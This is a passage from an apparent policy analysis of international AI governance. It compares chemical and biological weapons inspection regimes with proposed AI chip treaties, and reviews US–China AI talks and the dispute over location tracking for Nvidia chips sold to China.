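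But the treaty had advantages besides the industry's support. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so joining meant giving up little that the United States wanted to keep. On the day of the vote, President Clinton assured the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, that he was prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other members used it to weaken controls on dangerous exports, and Lott then backed it. The treaty passed with a margin of seven votes, so either the industry's support or Lott's could have been decisive.

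American support for inspection also had limits. The Senate required that no samples leave the country for analysis, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If an AI treaty needed Senate approval, the Senate might add similar exceptions.

### Who joined and who stayed out

China formally joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. China's legislature had approved the treaty the previous December, before the American vote, but the shared date suggests that China was waiting to see whether the United States would be bound too.

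Russia had promised to ratify before the treaty took effect but did so only in November 1997. It had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest declared stockpile, and destroying them would be expensive.

All three countries were therefore members well before April 2000, when the Schedule 2 ban began. The timing fits Drezner's argument that economic threats often work before anyone carries them out. It fits other explanations just as well, because none of the three still relied on chemical weapons for its defence, and each had reason to want the others' stockpiles destroyed.

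The countries that stayed out of the treaty are better evidence of how much trade restrictions influence the decision to join. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have remained outside for more than 25 years despite the restrictions. Israel signed the treaty but has not ratified it, even though it has a substantial chemical industry. Syria joined only in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after joining.

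The trade incentive seems to have worked best on governments that wanted to trade and had little use for the weapons. For the others, s − c in the acceptance rule was too negative for trade to offset. Syria also showed that the trade ban, which applies to countries outside the treaty, puts no pressure on a member that cheats unless the other members penalize it separately.

### Why drug companies resisted inspection

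The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

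American drug companies had lobbied against the protocol during the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Inspections put more of their secrets at risk than those of most chemical companies. A factory making chemical weapons for an army handles tonnes of ingredients, which inspectors can compare with declared amounts. But a small flask of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so the amount on hand is much weaker evidence. To tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, inspectors may need to examine the strains and methods that give a company its advantage.

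The drug companies also had less to lose by opposing inspection than chemical exporters, who risked losing customers. The draft protocol did not threaten to stop the drug companies from selling ordinary medicines to countries outside it.

Because c was higher for the drug companies and their trade was safe either way, the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. The companies' resistance was also only part of the reason the United States rejected the protocol. The Bush administration wanted to protect research on defences against germ weapons, and it might have rejected the protocol even if the companies had not objected.

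AI laboratories are more like drug companies than chemical companies, because their methods are their main asset. Many chemical companies facing inspection also had exports to protect, but American AI laboratories would not have that incentive. Nvidia would gain the chip sales, while OpenAI or Anthropic would have to admit the inspectors. Chinese laboratories would also have to admit inspectors, but they would get chips in return, so they might be easier to persuade than American ones.

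### Selling chips only to members

Belfield's proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). NPT members may export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only if it is placed under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under Belfield's plan, an international AI agency would set standards for the largest training runs and check whether each country enforced them. Countries that failed the check could not import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.

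He would introduce this in four steps. Chipmakers and the largest buyers would first report who owns each advanced chip, and six companies would be enough to start the registry. Auditors would then check the records at random, and manufacturers would later add security features to the chips. In the last step, members would refuse chips to countries the agency had not approved.

Belfield expects the incentive to be strong because chips go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Chips also come from very few suppliers. The sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. The agreement would need active help from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

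He envisions modest inspections, in which inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. That would keep c low, but the inspectors would depend on monitoring technology that is still immature.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed a more drastic plan because they think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that, so new models would have to be trained with less computation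 than some existing ones.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. This threshold is based on the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach that limit, so a cluster too small to declare could break the ban only very slowly.

The draft's trade rules resemble the chemical treaty's:

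- Members can normally sell AI chips to each other, and the treaty's technical body tracks every sale.
- Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside.
- Chipmaking machines need unanimous approval from an Executive Council even when both buyer and seller are members.

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because chips last only a few years, whereas a country that bought machines and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer. A country that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. They admit that past treaties offer little precedent for this. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and a government determined to leave an AI treaty might similarly refuse to hand over its chips.

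For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, companies would have to show inspectors all of their code and data, which is far more intrusive than testing for a listed chemical. Inspectors would have fewer new secrets to steal, because the draft allows only approved techniques in these runs and bans most research into better ones. But companies would then give up much of the competition that makes such secrets valuable.

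Besides offering rewards, limiting trade to members can reduce the number of governments whose consent an inspection system needs. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can do this by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries. This does not help if China's government is the one left outside.

### A rival with its own chip factories

Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import their advanced chips, would have a strong reason to join either agreement. The incentive weakens as a country learns to make its own chips. In the earlier example, the state refused inspection once substitutes had cut the value of the trade from 100 to 50. If a members-only market lowered q from 0.3 to 0.1, the same state would keep accepting inspection until the value fell to 37.5, so the market would delay a refusal but not prevent it.

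According to Epoch AI's production forecasts, China is still far from making enough AI chips to meet its own needs. But Chinese companies have shown little interest in the chips that Washington will license, which suggests that Beijing already values imports less than the forecasts imply.

Belfield replies that the existing export controls already encourage smuggling and domestic production, so his agreement would add little to either. In 2024, he thought smuggling was fairly small and Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". He also argues that the agreement would be less hostile to China than the existing controls, because it would give Beijing a way to regain access.

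The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because Washington fears espionage and Beijing is angry about the controls. China would then have to ask a body run by its rivals to certify it. Washington has also begun licensing second-tier chips for China without asking for inspections, which raises q and reduces the reward for accepting inspections.

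The NPT's history is another reason to doubt that suppliers would hold firm. India never signed the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. At the urging of the United States, the main nuclear exporters still agreed in 2008 to sell India civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections of its civilian plants alone. India was a large market and a useful partner against China. A country as large as China could reasonably expect chip suppliers to relent too.

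Scher and colleagues avoid excluding China by making it a founder of their proposed agreement. China and the United States would be the first two members of the Executive Council, and each could veto the Council's decisions. Chinese chip factories would be monitored in the same way as foreign ones, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Once China had joined, it therefore could not escape the rules by making its own chips.

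With this answer, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on China's leaders coming to fear superintelligence, rather than on access to chips, to persuade Beijing. In the acceptance rule, that means a very large s. They acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025. Access to chips would be an added benefit for China, but would serve as an incentive mostly for other countries. The treaty would back that incentive with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on countries that try to build superintelligence, whether or not they are members.

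China's veto would let it block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, and the United States could do the same. The draft AI treaty requires unanimity to start a challenge inspection, whereas under the chemical treaty an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent inspectors at declared sites and protection for whistleblowers, and each side would keep using its own intelligence. But challenge inspections are meant for cases such as a hidden data centre, which inspectors at declared sites would not cover.

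The rule on chipmaking machines would give each side similar power over the other's industry. Washington could keep the best lithography machines out of China, which would leave China dependent on imported chips and preserve some American leverage. But Beijing could veto new machines for factories in the United States, and Washington might find that harder to accept than the inspectors.

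## US–China AI talks under chip export controls, 2022–2024

In October 2022, the US government blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to deny China the chips and did not offer to resume sales in return for anything, whereas in earlier disputes with Moscow and Beijing it had usually offered trade as a reward or threatened to withdraw it. The US and China still reached several agreements about AI over the next two years, but none required either side to allow inspections.

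### A policy of denial

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) to keep advanced chips out of Chinese nuclear weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Companies would need a licence to sell China the chips, computers containing them, or certain machines for making them. Americans would also need one to help Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips. The bureau would refuse most applications by default, but would consider those for Chinese factories owned by American or allied companies case by case. The rule's explanation of its purpose describes Chinese military programmes at length and mentions no step Beijing could take to have the controls lifted.

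Three weeks before the rule took effect, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For advanced chips, it now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). A government with that aim has a high k in Grieco's formula, meaning that it cares so much about its rival's gains that it will turn down most deals that include chips, whatever it gets in return.

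The bureau also argued that it could not separate military buyers from civilian ones, because Chinese policy pushes civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. Sullivan repeated the point in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, saying that nobody could enforce a rule that allowed chips for one purpose but not another. Reliable inspections would have weakened this argument, but Washington had little reason to expect them after its visits to inspect computers in the 1990s.

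Denying China chips makes p and q equal in the acceptance rule, since China could expect the same few chips whether or not it cooperated. The trade term then drops out, and China would agree only to things whose security benefit exceeded the harm from disclosure. The rule therefore predicts only agreements that require little harmful disclosure. But it leaves out the possibility that Beijing would refuse even these, out of resentment or to get chips from Washington in exchange for cooperating.

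### From Bletchley to Geneva

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both signed its declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts four expansions of the controls under Biden, including this one. Later in November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI.

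US and Chinese experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with a Chinese account from the state broadcaster CGTN, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
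| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Global rules | Wider consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations as the "main channel" |
| Next step | Open lines of communication | Carrying out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

The American statement does not mention export controls, even though the delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers them. According to *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate essay from later that year, China resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from the controls.

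The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, blames a mismatch between the American technical experts, who came to talk about extreme risks, and the Chinese foreign policy experts, who wanted the controls lifted. This explanation is only partly fair. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department co-chaired the meeting, as Geopolitechs' *China's readout* notes. But the White House's list shows that the Chinese side also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, so it had people who could have discussed the technology if their instructions allowed it.

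The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement or decisions, and few people had expected any, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Neither government announced a date for a second round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published more than two years later, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, still described Geneva as the last official AI dialogue between the two governments.

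A week after the Geneva talks, China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit, the follow-up to Bletchley, although Zhipu, one of its leading AI developers, signed the companies' pledges there. The two countries cooperated more at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2024. In July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Washington supported it even though it called for a "non-discriminatory" environment, a term that fits Beijing's complaint about the chip controls. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so each government could support the other's without taking on legal obligations.

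### Nuclear talks and a nuclear promise

On 17 July 2024 China confirmed that it would not hold another round of talks on nuclear arms control. The previous round had taken place in November 2023, just before the Woodside summit. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four packages that the State Department had approved since November 2023, worth just over $1 billion in total. Lin said China would keep communicating about arms control only if Washington respected its "core interests".

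The Biden administration wanted nuclear talks to continue however badly the two governments got on elsewhere. DZRH's Reuters report *China says it has halted arms control talks with US over Taiwan* calls this "compartmentalization". The Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1975, when it rejected American trade terms but kept negotiating about missiles. In the 1990s, China instead linked the two issues in dispute, answering American demands about missile exports with demands about arms for Taiwan.

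The chip controls may have contributed to the suspension. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that Lin also referred to other American behaviour, and suggests that this included restrictions on technology. This is an interpretation, since Lin did not name chips. Kulacki also reports that a Chinese veteran of the unofficial nuclear talks had "lost heart" and believed that the United States had mobilised against China.

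Beijing may not have given up much by suspending the talks. American officials wanted more openness about China's nuclear forces, and one complained that they had learned nothing new in November. China was also expanding those forces quickly, from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 by January 2024, according to estimates cited in a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore. Another meeting would mainly have brought more questions about those forces, so cancelling it was an easy way to protest. The suspension shows Beijing will withhold security talks over an unrelated grievance, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would sacrifice talks it wanted.

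Four months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they called for prudence in developing military AI. Beijing's main summary, printed beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, includes the nuclear statement but leaves out military AI and the need to make AI safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included both points in a longer account the next day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), so the omission was probably a matter of emphasis.

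Xi objected to the chip controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them, Sullivan told reporters afterwards (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Neither leader publicly made the nuclear promise depend on chips. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025), analysts at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, considered the promise the most significant result of a year of diplomacy whose results were otherwise "modest". Neither side could check whether the other kept the promise. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

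China had not been ready to make this promise earlier. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was already urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons before Geneva. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused a month or two before to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that kept AI out of nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change, saying only "We did not have this agreement at Woodside." Washington had not relaxed its chip controls in between, so relief from them can't be the reason. Beijing may have preferred a promise to Washington alone to a text drafted by American allies, or it may have wanted something settled before Donald Trump took office in January.

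### Did the controls hold the talks back?

The case that export controls hindered the talks rests mainly on how Chinese experts saw them. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts*, a commentary on the Geneva talks, reports that most of these experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and the reach of American controls than about the dangers under discussion. A Project Syndicate essay reports that many thought the American approach was disingenuous, or a way to lock China into second place. The risks seemed distant to them, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Someone who believes this has good reason to treat proposed limits on AI as another export control.

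The two governments could probably have agreed on more. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, collected the month before the Geneva talks, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Their method has limits, since they graded the overlap by discussion and had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. Governments can also express concern about unreliable AI in similar words without being willing to show each other their test results. Still, a lack of common concerns does not explain why the talks produced so little.

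But nobody has published a proposal that China would have accepted without the controls. The Project Syndicate essay also gives reasons why the meeting produced little that are mostly unrelated to chips. Beijing treated the meeting as diplomacy with the United States first and AI policy second, and would not leave it to technical experts. The White House probably lacked the authority to regulate private AI companies, so it had few binding commitments to offer.

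The opposite reading is that China joined the talks despite the controls. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, takes this view in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), counting Geneva and Lima as constructive progress made while competition was intensifying. Sun blames the lack of deeper cooperation on the political climate, the secrecy around nuclear weapons, the difficulty of verification and a shortage of trust, and does not mention chips. Xiao puts more of the blame on Washington, complaining in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that American policy has moved from governing AI towards winning a race. Both scholars wrote in English around the time of Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing and hoped to encourage new talks, so they had reason to make the earlier ones look worth continuing.

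It is more plausible that the controls gave Beijing something to ask for than that, in a stronger version of the claim, China came because it was behind. Geneva put Chinese diplomats in a room with the officials who ran the controls. A government that is behind might want to slow the leader down, or at least learn what the leader is doing. But the Chinese experts who feared being locked into second place drew the opposite conclusion, because an agreement that freezes both sides where they are is a bad deal for the one behind. If the controls did give Beijing something to ask for, they helped bring China to the meeting and also helped make it unproductive. The Chinese complaint recorded in the table would fit both readings equally well.

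The public evidence suggests that the export controls did not prevent agreements that required little of China, and that they probably took up time and goodwill at the Geneva talks. It is unknown whether they prevented anything more ambitious, and the most useful evidence would be in records that remain closed. The case that they did would be stronger if the Geneva minutes showed China offering, say, an incident hotline in return for looser controls, or if China refused a second round and gave chips as the reason. The controls would matter much less if Washington never proposed a second round, or if China declined because of Taiwan.

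A rougher test is whether Chinese cooperation fell after each tightening, as it should have if the controls harmed the talks. China signed the Bletchley declaration and agreed to the Geneva talks within a month of the October 2023 expansion. This is only weak evidence against the first reading, because officials had spent months preparing the summits where China made these commitments, and cancelling would have been embarrassing.

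Beijing's later behaviour suggests it had reasons beyond chips for going to Geneva. Chip controls were absent from the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, partly because China felt less urgency about getting relief, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The two presidents still agreed to restart the AI dialogue. If Beijing had gone to Geneva only to get chips, its interest in talking should have faded along with its interest in American supply. Instead, its own concern about AI had apparently grown. Just before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and a challenge for both countries, as AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* reports. But Washington had by then begun licensing some better chips for China, so the revival could also mean that talks became easier once the dispute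 over chips was less intense.

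## Nvidia's chips for China and the dispute over location tracking

In 2025, American lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to report their location. Within three months, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips could already do this. The dispute was first about the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It later extended to the much stronger H200, which the US government began licensing for China in January 2026. The Chinese government limited purchases of both, so very few of the chips approved by the US had reached Chinese companies by late 2026.

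### The H20, banned and allowed again

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to stay within the American export limits. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that the chip had too little processing power to train large models well, but that its memory made it good at running finished ones. On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 125 per cent the same day, and China had just restricted exports of seven rare earths. In July, four days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it the licences.

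American officials disagreed about what the US had received in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US had allowed H20 sales to get rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. Lutnick also said the sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Washington had therefore set financial terms for the sales, and perhaps a condition about magnets, but had not asked for any information about Chinese AI.

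### How a chip can show where it is

The demand for transparency came from Congress. Smugglers had been buying advanced chips through companies in third countries and sending them to China, and lawmakers wanted a way to detect when a chip had left its approved destination.

The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

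Real networks are slower than this, because cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delays. A data centre that has reported its true location can therefore look further away than it is, so the method needs servers fairly close to the chips. It is also too imprecise to show which side of some borders a chip is on. Half a millisecond corresponds to 50 kilometres, which is more than the distance between Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

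Like the American visits to exported computers in the 1990s, location checks show where a machine is but not what it is calculating. They also do not show who is renting it from abroad. The Commerce Department addressed that separately in November 2026 with a rule on remote access, which the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). On the scale of disclosure from talks to on-site inspection, location checks are closest to a chip count, though an incomplete one because they cover only chips that American companies sell.

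### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with existing techniques.

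The act would let the Commerce Department choose a method other than timed signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and statements from companies as alternatives. These options differ greatly in how much they would prove. A company that is smuggling chips can sign a false statement. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring short notice, so a dishonest owner might have time to move things around before the auditors arrived.

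The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the act to pass, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had announced optional software in December 2025 that lets data centre owners monitor their own chips, including their location.

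Three companies that develop location technology told Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency citing NBC. The companies acknowledged in their letter that they stood to profit from the requirement, but their argument is reasonable for a country like Malaysia, where Washington's main worry is that chips will be sent on to China. The industry association feared that the requirement would instead lead buyers to go elsewhere.

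By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes the act and two other chip bills, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Both chambers still had to approve the bill, and the news agency Bloomberg expected them to do so within days. One of the other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that sales of the older H200 could still be licensed case by case.

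China had objected in July, when Congress was moving to add the three bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By then Beijing had been acting on its suspicions about tracking for a year.

### Beijing summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's security risks. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American experts had described Nvidia's location tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It offered no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

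Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a longer reply that they also had no kill switches or spyware, and that such features would help hackers. The reply was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, because some American commentators wanted the features that Chinese officials feared.

A location check does not need a shutdown function, but both require a chip that accepts some outside instructions and stores secret data its owner can't read. A buyer who can't examine everything inside the chip has to trust the manufacturer's claim that it accepts only a few instructions. Beijing also knew that Congress could order Nvidia to add features to later chips, whatever the company had promised about this one.

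In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. H20 sales fell as a result. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter to April 2025, before the American licence requirement took effect, but sold only about $50 million in the quarter to October, even though American permission had been restored.

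Beijing probably had other motives besides security. The Financial Times also reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had angered senior Chinese leaders and helped turn regulators against the H20. Rhodium Group points to Chinese energy efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred data centres from installing H20s. Those rules came before the Chip Security Act was introduced, so fear of American tracking laws can't explain them.

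### How many H200s arrived

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to consider each application individually, require a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first, and cap sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. The government collected its share as an import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing.

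Most of the approved chips never reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the licence records public in November. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing then applied its own limits. Companies had to tell the authorities how many H200s they wanted and why, as The Straits Times reported in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Beijing might allow less than half of the total they had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

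| Stage | Period | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by Washington (Nvidia and AMD) | December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 |
| Requested by Chinese companies | By July 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering | July 2026 | About 200,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | By mid-August 2026 | About 20,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Perhaps 80,000 |

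By a rough estimate, Nvidia had sold fewer than one in ten of the approved chips by late October. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending that month, which would be about 80,000 chips if they cost $30,000 each. Earlier sales would add little to that total, since Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in mid-July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

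Some of those chips were of limited use. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, could not supply the power to run them.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped sending licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The China sales made up a little over 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. With so little revenue from China, Nvidia has less reason than it had in early 2025 to fight Congress over the terms of sale, though it may still hope to win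 the market back.

Chinese companies had asked for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing was willing to let in, so the Chinese government largely caused the "paucity of orders" that Bessent described that month. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of split between companies and their government.

### A check that the buyer can avoid

A government that refuses inspectors may still hope to keep trading, but a buyer who doesn't want a tracker built into a chip has to refuse the chip too. In the acceptance rule, this makes p equal to 1 and q equal to 0, which gives the seller the most leverage possible. China would buy as long as the trade was worth more than the harm it expected from the tracker (t > c − s).

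However, t is the advantage of an American chip over whatever the buyer would use instead, so it shrinks as the alternatives improve. Suppose China values that advantage at 10 and sees the tracker as a loss it values at 4. It buys the chip. If Huawei's chips improve until the advantage is worth only 3, China stops buying, and Washington loses both the sale and the information. Threatening to withdraw the chips doesn't help at that point. Adding the tracker also gives China another reason to fund the improvement in Huawei's chips.

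The example assumes that c stays the same, but Beijing's estimate of c probably changed the most. In July 2025 no law required trackers, and there was no public evidence of a hidden one. The proposal alone gave regulators a reason, or an excuse, to discourage purchases. A seller can therefore lose sales over a proposed check before the check provides any information.

It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's concern was sincere. Beijing probably wasn't convinced that Nvidia could switch off its chips remotely, since it considered admitting 200,000 of them a year later. But it may have thought this was possible, which would help explain why it let in a limited number and asked every buyer for a justification. A wish to protect Huawei would explain the same policy, so the motive can't be inferred from the purchase limits.

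Chinese companies might find physical audits less alarming than a tracking feature they can't examine, because an auditor who counts chips in a warehouse can't turn them off and the host can see everything the auditor does. Beijing would have to let the auditors in, however. Rhodium Group noted in 2025 that amendments to the act had moved towards physical audits, which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, preferred. Letting buyers inspect the tracking software could also reduce their alarm, provided they could confirm that the chip ran that software and nothing else.

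The dilemma is weaker for countries without a chip industry. A data centre in Malaysia that rejects an American tracker gives up the best chips available and can't buy comparable ones at home. It could turn to Huawei, but Huawei has no chips to spare. So for the next few years, location checks are more likely to work against smuggling into China than on chips sold to China openly.

### What China has in place of Nvidia

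Outsiders don't know Huawei's output precisely. For 2025, Rhodium Group cites an estimate from US officials that Huawei could produce 200,000 AI chips, and other projections of 700,000 or more, which include processor dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is about twice the higher estimate and more than seven times the lower one. These figures are numbers of chips, not measures of performance. Growth may slow once Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts runs out.

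By declining Nvidia's chips, China passed up roughly as much processing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, assuming the 879,000 chips that Washington approved were all about as powerful as an H200.

James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips dominated China's market. Their share of sales is weak evidence that they were as good as foreign chips, because Beijing was keeping most of the competition out. The companies' requests for more than 400,000 H200s suggest that they still found domestic chips too scarce or too poor for some of their work.

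DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, with official encouragement, DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, but had run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while using Ascend to run the model. Training is much harder to move to a new chip than running a finished model, because it needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. In July 2026 Chinese officials told DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy some H200s.

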